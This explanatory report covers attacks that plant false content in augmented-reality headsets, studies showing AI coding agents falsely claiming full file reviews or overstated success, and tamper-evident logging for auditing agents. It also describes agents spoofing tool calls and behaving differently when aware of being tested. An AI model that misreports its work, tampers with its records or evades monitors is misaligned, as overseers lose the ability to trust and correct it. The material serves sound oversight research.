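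A block-building app placed virtual copies of three real blocks on the table, and touching one started a 10-second video advertisement. A desk-tidying app disguised the containers people needed by drawing flowers over the waste bin, fruit over a file tray, and pens and scissors over a water cup. A shopping app altered identical products to make the more expensive one look more attractive. It put a Nike logo on the more expensive T-shirt and "Abibas" on the cheaper one. A navigation app displayed a virtual wet-floor sign, folding table and stack of boxes along the route.

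| False content | Effect | Number of people, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of blocks | Touched at least one | 26 (100%) |
| Copies of blocks | Mistook at least one for a real block | 22 (85%) |
| Bin disguised as a flower pot | Gave up that part of the task | 22 (85%) |
| Cup disguised as a pen holder | Gave up that part of the task | 17 (65%) |
| Tray disguised as a fruit basket | Gave up that part of the task | 7 (27%) |
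| Altered products | Let the false design influence their choice | 22 or 23, depending on the product (85–88%) |
| Invented obstacles | Walked around at least one | 23 (88%) |
| Invented obstacles | Mistook at least one for a real object | 3 (12%) |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as success rates of 85% to 100%. That range excludes the two weaker disguises, and the 100% includes people who touched a block out of curiosity or to check whether it was real.

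The shopping result is hard to interpret because the products in each pair were identical. Apart from price, the false design was the only difference people could mention when explaining their choice. Still, 19 people preferred the Nike shirt even though it cost more, which suggests that the false design did influence them. Nobody was spending their own money, so the effect in a shop could be smaller.

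### Recognising a fake doesn't undo its effect

Of the 23 people who walked around an obstacle, 20 knew it was virtual. One explained that the obstacle "might be hiding something real underneath". The paper's introduction says that 88% walked around obstacles they recognised, but the detailed results give 20 of 26, or 77%.

This worry was sensible, because when the headset draws a virtual box over the camera's picture of the floor, the box can hide a real hazard. If a detour takes two seconds and tripping is as bad as losing ten minutes, the detour is worthwhile when the chance of a hidden hazard is above 1 in 300. An attacker who wants to steer someone therefore only needs to make them think the chance is that high.

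With the disguised bin, eleven people could tell that the flowers were virtual, but they assumed that the whole flower pot was virtual too and never considered that there might be a real object under it. Many shoppers also recognised the designs as virtual but still used them to choose. An overseer who knows that something is fake still has to find out what is really there.

No participant's first explanation for the odd events was an attack. For the advertisements, seven people blamed a bug, seven correctly thought they were part of the experiment, one suggested they were a free app's advertising, and one suggested a sponsor's joke. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cover story may have encouraged harmless explanations, so the result is weak evidence of how suspicious people would be at work. But people who blame a bug may well keep using the app, which is what an attacker would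 want.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the most successful attacks were the hardest to detect, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants rated the shopping and navigation apps as more plausible and easier to use, with usability scores of about 80 out of 100, against about 70 for the other two. But most people recognised the invented obstacles as fake, while most mistook a copied block for a real one. The ratings seem to measure how smoothly a task went, which is a poor guide to whether people could spot the fake.

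Touch was a more reliable check than sight. Shadows, edges and colours revealed some fakes, but the camera video made real objects look slightly unreal too. Looking for fakes took effort, and one participant said it soon became tiring.

### When the headset replaces the whole room

An attacker with more control could replace everything the wearer sees. For *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) built a 3D model of a real room. While people were looking at the room through a headset's cameras, the software switched from live video to the model, manipulated what they saw, and switched back.

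The model allows tricks from virtual reality such as redirected walking. For example, the software can turn the view slightly more or less than the wearer turns, so they walk in a different direction without realising it.

Wombacher and colleagues tested a method that exploits the same inattention as stage magic. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation. They couldn't detect the switch in another run even after the researchers told them that a manipulation had happened.

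This is worse for an overseer than a false object, because the overseer can no longer see the real scene to compare it with the display. A model made in advance would also leave out anything that had happened since. If a machine's arm had moved, the wearer could walk into it while looking at a convincing picture of empty space.

### The cost of staying alert

Telling people to be more careful also has drawbacks. In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023), 21 people watched a box on a real computer screen through a headset and clicked as soon as it turned from red to green. In a later round, the headset sometimes drew a second box in front of the real one, partly transparent and slightly out of line so that the real one stayed visible.

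| What the headset added | Clicked too early | Slow to click correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Green box while the real one was red | 15 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Red box while the real one was red | 6 of 21 | 13 of 15 |
| Red box as the real one turned green | Not applicable | 16 of 21 |
| Green box as the real one turned green | Not applicable | 14 of 21 |
| Nothing, in the same round | 0 of 84 | 33 of 84 |
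| Nothing, in the earlier round | 0 of 168 | 10 of 168 |

The false green box fooled most people, even though they could see the real one. When the added box was the right colour, two-thirds were slow, meaning more than two standard deviations from the group's average in the earlier round, so an accurate overlay can also slow people down.

The most relevant row for vigilance is the one for the same round with nothing added, where people were slow on 39% of clicks, compared with 6% in the earlier round. Cheng and colleagues think people became more cautious after seeing false boxes, but the boxes came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness may also have contributed. In interviews, participants described ways of defending themselves, some of which backfired.

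### How far the results carry

The groups are small, so the percentages are rough. If 22 of 26 people mistake a copied block for a real one, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. Even if 14% of people would notice the switched room, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 20 did. Most people would be fooled even at the most favourable of these rates, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

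It is less clear whether professionals would do better, because no experiment described here tested trained overseers with a real stake in the outcome. Of the 26 people who used the Vision Pro, 19 had tried such devices no more than five times. The participants were trying to build, tidy or shop, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. An inspector who knows a machine well might spot an extra valve immediately. But a real inspection would last much longer than the 25 minutes participants spent on their tasks, and the inspector's attention would probably fade.

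Wang and colleagues also had advantages that a real attacker might lack, because they aligned the copied blocks by hand and didn't break into an app from outside. Better software for reconstructing scenes is likely to reduce the need for manual alignment. The study also had no comparison group that used the apps without false content, although few people would probably have given up looking for a plainly visible waste bin.

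These studies are a good reason not to rely on vigilance as the main safeguard, but an employer can't use them to estimate how often a particular crew would be fooled.

### Limits on what apps may draw

The headset's operating system could restrict where apps draw. A research system called Arya uses the device's sensors to find objects that matter for safety, such as road signs, and changes any virtual content that would cover them. A rule like this could have protected the waste bin if bins had been on the list of protected objects. But Arya doesn't analyze the meaning of what an app draws, as Wang and colleagues point out, so it would allow a false arrow beside a sign.

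Screening apps before release is hard for a similar reason. A malicious app that draws a table in a corridor uses the same functions as a furniture shop's app that draws one in a living room.

Rules also have to cover apps that run together. *When the User Is Inside the User Interface*, by Cheng, Bhattacharya and colleagues, examines how headset platforms handle virtual content that occupies the same space. If one app can cover another's warning, an overseer could miss it. The operating system could reserve part of the view for warnings, as a kind of trusted path, but this wouldn't help an overseer checking the headset's own software.

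### Marks on virtual objects

Wang and colleagues propose that the system should record where every displayed object came from and be able to show this to the wearer. Permanent outlines would make virtual objects less convincing, which many app developers want to avoid. Eighteen of their participants preferred marks that depend on the situation, such as ones that appear when the wearer is about to touch something.

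Nobody yet knows how well marking virtual objects works. Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025), in *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion*, propose a way to test whether marks stop people misremembering virtual objects as real, but report no results. Bank customers have typed their passwords despite a missing security picture, which gives some reason to doubt that marks would work. For the marks to work, the operating system would at least have to draw them itself, because a malicious app would leave them off its fakes.

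Even perfect marking of virtual objects wouldn't have helped the 20 people who walked around obstacles they already knew were virtual. Some changes also add no object that could be marked. In *Challenges and New Directions in Augmented Reality, Computer Security, and Neuroscience*, Baldassi, Kohno and colleagues (2018) warned that an app could shift the colours of a scene slightly until the wearer's vision adapted. A soldier who relies on small differences in camouflage might then confuse friend and enemy. The researchers described this as a possible future threat and did not test it.

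A button that hides all virtual content would be more useful than marks, because it would show what is behind that content. The walkers could have pressed it and seen an empty floor. The button would not reveal a replaced room, though, if the software that drew the replacement also controlled which content was labeled virtual.

### Looking without the headset

Taking the headset off is the simplest way to check the scene independently. Software can't alter what the wearer sees without it, and the wearer doesn't need to understand how the attack works. A flip-up visor would make this quick enough to do often. With a transparent display, a physical switch that cuts power to the graphics would have much the same effect.

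The check works best when the wearer has a particular question, such as whether there is really a table in the corridor. It works less well as a general search for differences, because the wearer has to compare the room with what they remember the headset showing. A checklist of things to confirm, such as the position of each valve, would help. Like other spot checks, it should happen at unpredictable times.

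Someone overseeing a machine from another city can't check what a headset shows by taking it off, because they would see only their own office. They need a second camera or a person at the site.

### Comparing raw and displayed video

In *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025), a headset swapped labels in a miniature city. Two of the three people in a pilot test didn't notice, and drove a toy car to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. Software could compare what the cameras recorded with what the headset displayed, but the check would need to interpret meaning, since a small change can matter a great deal.

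The same researchers built a detector called VIM-Sense, described by Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*. It works as follows:

1. It takes a frame of the raw video and the matching frame with the virtual content added.
2. It reads any text in both frames.
3. It sends the frames and the text to an AI model that can interpret images.
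4. The model describes the real scene and the virtual content, considers whether the addition changes the meaning of the scene, and answers yes or no to whether it could mislead or harm someone.

They tested it on 452 pairs of videos, of which 241 contained an attack. It caught 215 of the attacks and raised 24 false alarms on the 211 harmless pairs, for an overall accuracy of 88.94%. It did best when the attack replaced a phrase (95%) and worst when the attack added a misleading symbol or object (77%).

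Real attacks would be much rarer than in this test. If one overlay in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 127 false alarms for every attack caught. The model might raise fewer false alarms in everyday use, because the researchers designed many of the harmless examples to resemble attacks. When they told the model to assume that users are easily fooled, it caught 13 more attacks, but false alarms rose from 24 to 125.

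The best results came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. Speed is also likely to improve, but the measured delay averaged 7.07 seconds, and 7.17 in a trial on a phone. In that time, a person walking at a normal pace covers about 10 metres, more than the length of the 8-metre room in the Vision Pro study, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 100 metres. Xiu and Gorlatova consider the delay acceptable for assembly training, indoor navigation and searching for things, but possibly too long for driving or working beside a robot.

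The check seems unlikely to finish in time for indoor navigation if the false content is an obstacle a few steps ahead. The system could instead hold back each new overlay until the check finishes. That would suit a price label or an instruction to close a valve, but not an outline that has to follow a moving robot arm. For slower tasks, the system could also show content immediately and delay only the consequential action, such as approving a purchase.

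The check is also only as reliable as its raw video. In Xiu and Gorlatova's tests, the app that drew the virtual content also captured both frames. That is fine for an experiment, but a malicious app with the same role could send two harmless frames and display something else. The operating system should therefore capture the raw video before any app can alter it, and the final picture after the last app has finished. A camera that signs its images could prove where the raw frame came from, but the checker would still need a trustworthy copy of what the wearer saw. If the operating system is in doubt, both the raw video and the final picture have to come from separate equipment.

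People can also make the comparison if they have both videos. After a short explanation of such attacks, 26 people viewed pairs from the test set, and their average agreement with the researchers' labels was 4.53 out of 5. A second person watching both feeds might therefore catch an altered sign that the wearer misses.

### A misplaced instrument in surgery

Surgeons already rely on displays that combine images with computed positions. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In September 2023 its supplier, Acclarent, told hospitals to stop using one type of curette, a scraping instrument, with TruDi until they had installed new software.

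The US Food and Drug Administration's recall record, *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), states that the display showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. It lists possible consequences including leaking brain fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. The regulator gives the cause as "Software Design Change". The record doesn't mention AI or report any injuries from the fault.

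Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi in 2021 to identify parts of the anatomy and plot a path between two points. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the regulator had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. Several reports can describe the same incident, and the totals can't be converted to rates without the number of operations in each period.

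Two patients who had strokes after surgery are suing, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a link. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The regulator found that a software change made a display show an instrument in the wrong place, which is a narrower claim than saying that AI hurt patients.

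A surgeon can test this kind of display by touching a known landmark with the instrument and checking whether the screen shows the instrument there. The 2023 fault affected particular curettes, so the surgeon would have had to do the test with the curette itself.

More of these displays are coming. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the FDA had authorised a system for keyhole joint surgery that lays a 3D model over live video from inside the joint. An AI system builds the model from scans taken before the operation, so it may not match tissue that has moved or that the surgeon has cut. A control that removes the model would let the surgeon check it against the live video, as long as the video reaches the screen without passing through the software that draws the model.

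## How often AI agents misreport their own work

A surgeon can test a navigation display by touching a known landmark, but someone who delegates a job to an AI agent often has only the agent's report to read once the work is over. In the autumn of 2026, several research teams compared such reports with records of what the agents had done and found that the two often didn't match.

### The record and the report

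The software around an agent keeps a log of each tool call the agent makes, such as opening a file or running a command, along with the result. The agent writes its report afterwards and chooses what to mention. In an example from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, an agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only commands that read and searched files, with no test run.

The log is better evidence than the agent's report, but few people would want to read it. In the median session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims about them, and reports mention only about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, because a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. To measure how much information readers lose, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored an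 average of 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code as in other sessions, so a sparse report is only weak evidence of a problem with the code.

When an agent followed its original plan, the order of actions in its report matched the log fairly well. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). This measure is coarse, with about four claims per report, but it suggests that reports are least accurate about the sessions in which the agent improvised most.

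People rely on the reports anyway. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a task and return to a finished result, and others who state a goal in ordinary language and barely review the code. An agent that resumes a long job also relies on notes from an earlier session, so a false statement in those notes can become the basis for further work.

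### Five long reviews

OverclaimBench, which Tosato's team released in September 2026, tests whether agents open all the files they have to review and, if they don't, whether they admit it. It has five tasks:

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the settings of a cloud computing system | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
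| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 |

All of these tasks were feasible. The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files, and even the largest task used only 76% of the amount of text that the most limited commercial model could hold at once. The instructions were neutral and asked the agent to explain the scope of its review.

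The team tested eight commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model was to do each task 20 times, for a total of 1,200 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software reviews, which left 1,140.

The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line found in no other file for that task appeared in the output of a tool used by the agent or any of its helper agents. This standard is generous. In 17.8% of the runs that met it for every file, the agent had read less than half of the text.

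For each incomplete run, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's report and a list of the unopened files. It judged whether the agent had admitted not opening them, failed to mention it or claimed a full review. When it judged every incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of them.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted this in 152 of those runs, falsely claimed a full review in 409, and did not disclose the gap in 213. Tosato's team counts the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, as misleading.

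In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 once told the user that 113 unread proofs were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
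|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
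| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims but usually did not disclose what it had skipped, so a check for false statements alone would have rated it far too highly.

By these counts, a reader learned little from a report that admitted no gaps. Before the reader saw the report, the chance that the agent had opened every file was 32%. If we assume that agents with complete reviews never reported a gap, 366 of the 988 reports that admitted none came from complete reviews, so the chance rose only to 37%. For Claude Opus 5 it rose from 39% to 52%. For GPT-5.6-luna it rose from 22% to 23%, so that model's reports were barely more informative than a display that always reads "normal".

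### Missed defects

The planted defects show what the unread files could cost the user.

| Outcome of the review | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Left the gap out | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Admitted a gap | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything, mainly because they had not seen the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence had fully appeared in their tools' output and only 1.8% of the rest.

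Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the other files. Admissions were also more common on the proofs, where defects were hard to spot. The 1.8 is a rough figure because the table pools all five tasks.

An agent can open a file without checking its contents. Researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked the model to certify it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, then certified the proof and said it had checked the proof line by line. The activity record can't show that this claim is false, because it records only that the text reached the model.

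### Sharing the reading among helpers

An agent can split a long review among helper agents, so Tosato's team ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the models, requiring helpers in half and forbidding them in the rest. With helpers, agents opened 97.3% of the files on average, compared with 86.9% without them, and reported 69.6% of the defects, compared with 49.9%.

With helpers, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but this doesn't by itself show that the agents became less honest. Users would be better off with helpers because the agents do more of the work, though the agents' reports are no more informative. With helpers, 67.5% of all reviews were complete, compared with about 69% of those whose reports mentioned no gap.

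### Reports on ordinary coding jobs

OverclaimBench covers one kind of claim on tasks that its researchers wrote. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real work, one per session. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

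The study used a separate set of 339 claims, which agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, to find out what kinds of claim go wrong.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent sent its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A guess about why audio was silent, stated as fact |
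| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two groups. The claims all come from problems that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so subtler errors may be underrepresented.

Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it had not yet put the result in the pull request (a proposed set of changes awaiting approval) where its user wanted it. A reviewer who looked only for invented actions would have missed this. The agent delivered the result only after the user challenged its claim.

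Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3). The agents' recorded responses and tool calls took an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6). Some of this effort went into finishing or repairing the work, so the bad report did not cause all of it. These figures exclude the time people spent reading and thinking, and the harm from false claims that nobody noticed.

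### A detector that compares the two

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the activity record. It works as follows:

1. It receives the complete report and the relevant record up to that point, but nothing the user or agent wrote later.
2. It picks out the claims that the record can confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the record, using the four kinds of error as a guide.
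4. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its reasons, with the evidence.

In one case, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the code used a "Load more" button. The same model did not flag the claim when it was given the same material and simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

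The researchers scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Their measure combines precision, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated F1 once for unfaithful claims and once for faithful ones, then took the average. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple question 80.42%. The published scores imply these counts:

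| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

That is about one false alarm for every ten reports, which most teams could probably tolerate. Some of the alarms were pedantic. In one case, an agent said that an installation had created a certain file, which that installation normally does. FaithDetector flagged the statement because the agent had not checked that the file existed.

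The detector may do worse outside this test. The test excluded claims that the records could not confirm or refute, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Still, the detector needs no access to a model's internal activity, and a person can check the evidence it cites.

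### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied the problem from the user's side in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for accounts of agents handling a delegated task badly. They sorted 6,623 such accounts into 23 categories.

Misrepresentation made up 17.3% of the accounts, including 10.3% in which agents misreported their own actions. It was less common than wasted time or resources (29.0%, including stopping too early) and failure to follow instructions or plans (26.8%).

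These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work. People can't complain about a false report they believed. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the one from Reddit. The same users tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice.

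One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, now always reviews the changes themselves "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

### Why the rates differ

| Source | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tosato | Reviews with unopened files that the agent did not disclose | 54.6% of runs |
| Tosato | Reviews with a false claim of full reading | 35.9% of runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% of reports |
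| Yang and colleagues | False or unsupported claims, among those the records could settle | About 21% of claims |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that the report mentions | 9.4% of actions |
| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints about misrepresentation | 17.3% of complaints |

The second and third rates are probably close by coincidence, because they measure different things. OverclaimBench concerns one claim, that the agent read everything, on tasks designed to make thorough reading tedious. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce misleading reports, and the researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The study of coding sessions examined ordinary jobs and counted any false or unsupported claim, including mistaken technical explanations. It did not count silence alone about unfinished work, which makes up a third of the misleading reports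 in OverclaimBench.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had an AI judge assess the agents' claims, and it rated 35.3% of them unsupported. When the researchers checked 99 of its decisions by hand, agreement was poor and the judge was much too lenient towards the agents, so they draw no conclusion from the figure. Yang and colleagues' lower rate of 21%, from the same collection, also reflects a different standard, because they did not call a claim unfaithful merely because nobody had tested it.

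False or unsupported claims seem to cluster in certain reports. The reports averaged just under six claims that the records could settle. If each claim had an independent 21% chance of being false or unsupported, about 75% of reports with six claims would contain at least one such claim, but only 37% of all the reports did. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained more than one. Someone who finds one such claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of the report.

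Overseers will find the OverclaimBench figures a better guide to long reviews in which skipped work leaves no visible trace, and the 37% figure a better guide to everyday coding.

### Developers' figures and newer models

Some of the developers' own measurements are more encouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is also less honest under pressure, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently despite being unsure. Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading share in OverclaimBench, so a model can be fairly good at one kind of honesty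 and poor at another.

Results for the same model can differ widely between tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, the model gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, 40% of Fable 5's runs ended in a misleading report. Both figures may be correct because the tests differ, but a customer who had seen only the first would probably have underestimated the risk of a misleading report from a long file review.

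An earlier OpenAI model, o3, also made false claims about its own actions. According to Tosato's team, OpenAI reduced these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. If they had the same training, it did not carry over to work that was possible but tedious.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changes the model's behaviour. OverclaimBench used natural-sounding instructions to reduce this effect, but its overclaiming rates would be too low if agents overclaim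 more when they think nobody is watching.

The OverclaimBench results are a little dated, because Fable 5 has had two successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the latest versions communicate more clearly. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since clear writing also makes false claims easier to believe.

### Divergence without proof of intent

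This is good evidence that agents' reports diverge from the records, but it doesn't show that agents mean to deceive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think an agent that wrongly announces success may believe it has succeeded. An agent could also misreport without aiming to mislead because its training rewarded the appearance of success, or because it recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected.

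An overseer can check a report against the activity record without knowing why the agent misreported, but only if the record is complete. Some of the agent software in OverclaimBench stored the helpers' activity separately. The researchers had to add it to the main record, because otherwise files that a helper had read would have looked unopened and some honest reports would have looked false. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of 395 challenged claims because they could not tell from the records what had happened.

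The record also has to be genuine, because a false report that matched a falsified record would pass FaithDetector and every other comparison described here. So it matters who keeps the record. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records tried ways of tampering with those records. Tosato's team cites an analysis by the evaluation group METR that found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

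## Whether outside records and independently drawn approval screens help

Some agents have tried to tamper with the records people use to check them, so it matters who writes those records and who can change them. Similarly, a person who approves an agent's next action usually relies on a description of it, so it matters who writes that description.

### What a hash chain can reveal

A hash chain links the entries in a log so that later changes become visible. Suppose an agent's software logs three events: the agent read some invoices (e₁), emailed a summary to the auditor (e₂) and deleted a draft (e₃). For each entry, the software computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

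h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

It signs h₃ and sends a copy to someone outside. If anyone later changes the recipient in e₂, h₂ changes, and so does h₃, which no longer matches the outside copy. Deleting e₂ has the same effect. Without the outside copy, whoever holds the signing key could alter an entry, recompute the later hashes and sign again.

Suppose the agent also emailed the invoices to a stranger, and the software never logged it. The hashes and the signature are still valid, because the missing event was never part of the calculation. They would also be valid if the software had logged a test that never ran. The chain protects the log only against changes made after the software wrote it.

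The test-ban monitoring network can detect missing data partly because its stations transmit continuously, so a lost frame leaves a gap. An agent acts at irregular times, so a quiet period in its log doesn't necessarily mean that an entry is missing. Numbering the entries may not help, because software that skips an event can give its number to the next one, leaving no gap in the sequence.

### Proving a violation and proving there was none

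*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what an auditor can conclude from such logs. Its main example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor and the firm must agree on which policy and which emails the claim covers, which records would decide it, who writes those records, and what the decision rule is. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

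An agent might send two emails in a month, both approved, or it might also send a third without approval and leave it out of its log. An auditor who has only the log sees the same entries in both cases, however securely the log is signed. If the claim is that every email was approved, "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

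A violation is easier to prove because one logged instance is enough. If the log contains an email to a forbidden address, the agent broke the rule, whatever else the log omits. When the violation is a missing approval, the auditor also needs someone else to supply a complete record of approvals. This assumes that the firm may leave actions out of the log but never invents them. That is reasonable for entries that incriminate the firm, although faulty software could log one by mistake.

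To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that the agent's side doesn't write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments and the gateway lists four. This mismatch doesn't prove that the agent's log is incomplete, because a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. The proposed remedy is for the gateway to record which program sent each message.

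Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, starting on the same postponed dates as the human oversight duties. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

### A log kept outside the agent's software

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment from *Hearsay*, in which Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 runs, while a log kept outside aider exposed all of them.

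The chain was bound to score zero, because a chain computed over a false log is still valid. The outside log's perfect score is more informative, although this was its easiest test.

The software that drives an agent, called a harness, must exchange messages with the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues recorded this activity from outside the harness, logging every message in each direction, every program started and every file changed. A program then compared this log with the harness's own. It treated entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's log as inventions or alterations.

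| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged for invented or altered text |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Logs in five formats, from runs with a second model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with a third model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the second test makes the method look more accurate than it was. The researchers exempted some text that a harness may legitimately add, but they chose some of those exemptions after reading the logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 clean logs. The third test is better evidence because they set every rule before the runs began. Its tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method still needs to be tested on long tasks.

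The outside log also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with the third model, SWE-agent's log lacked calls that the model had made. The entries in those logs were accurate, and a reader would not have known that calls were missing.

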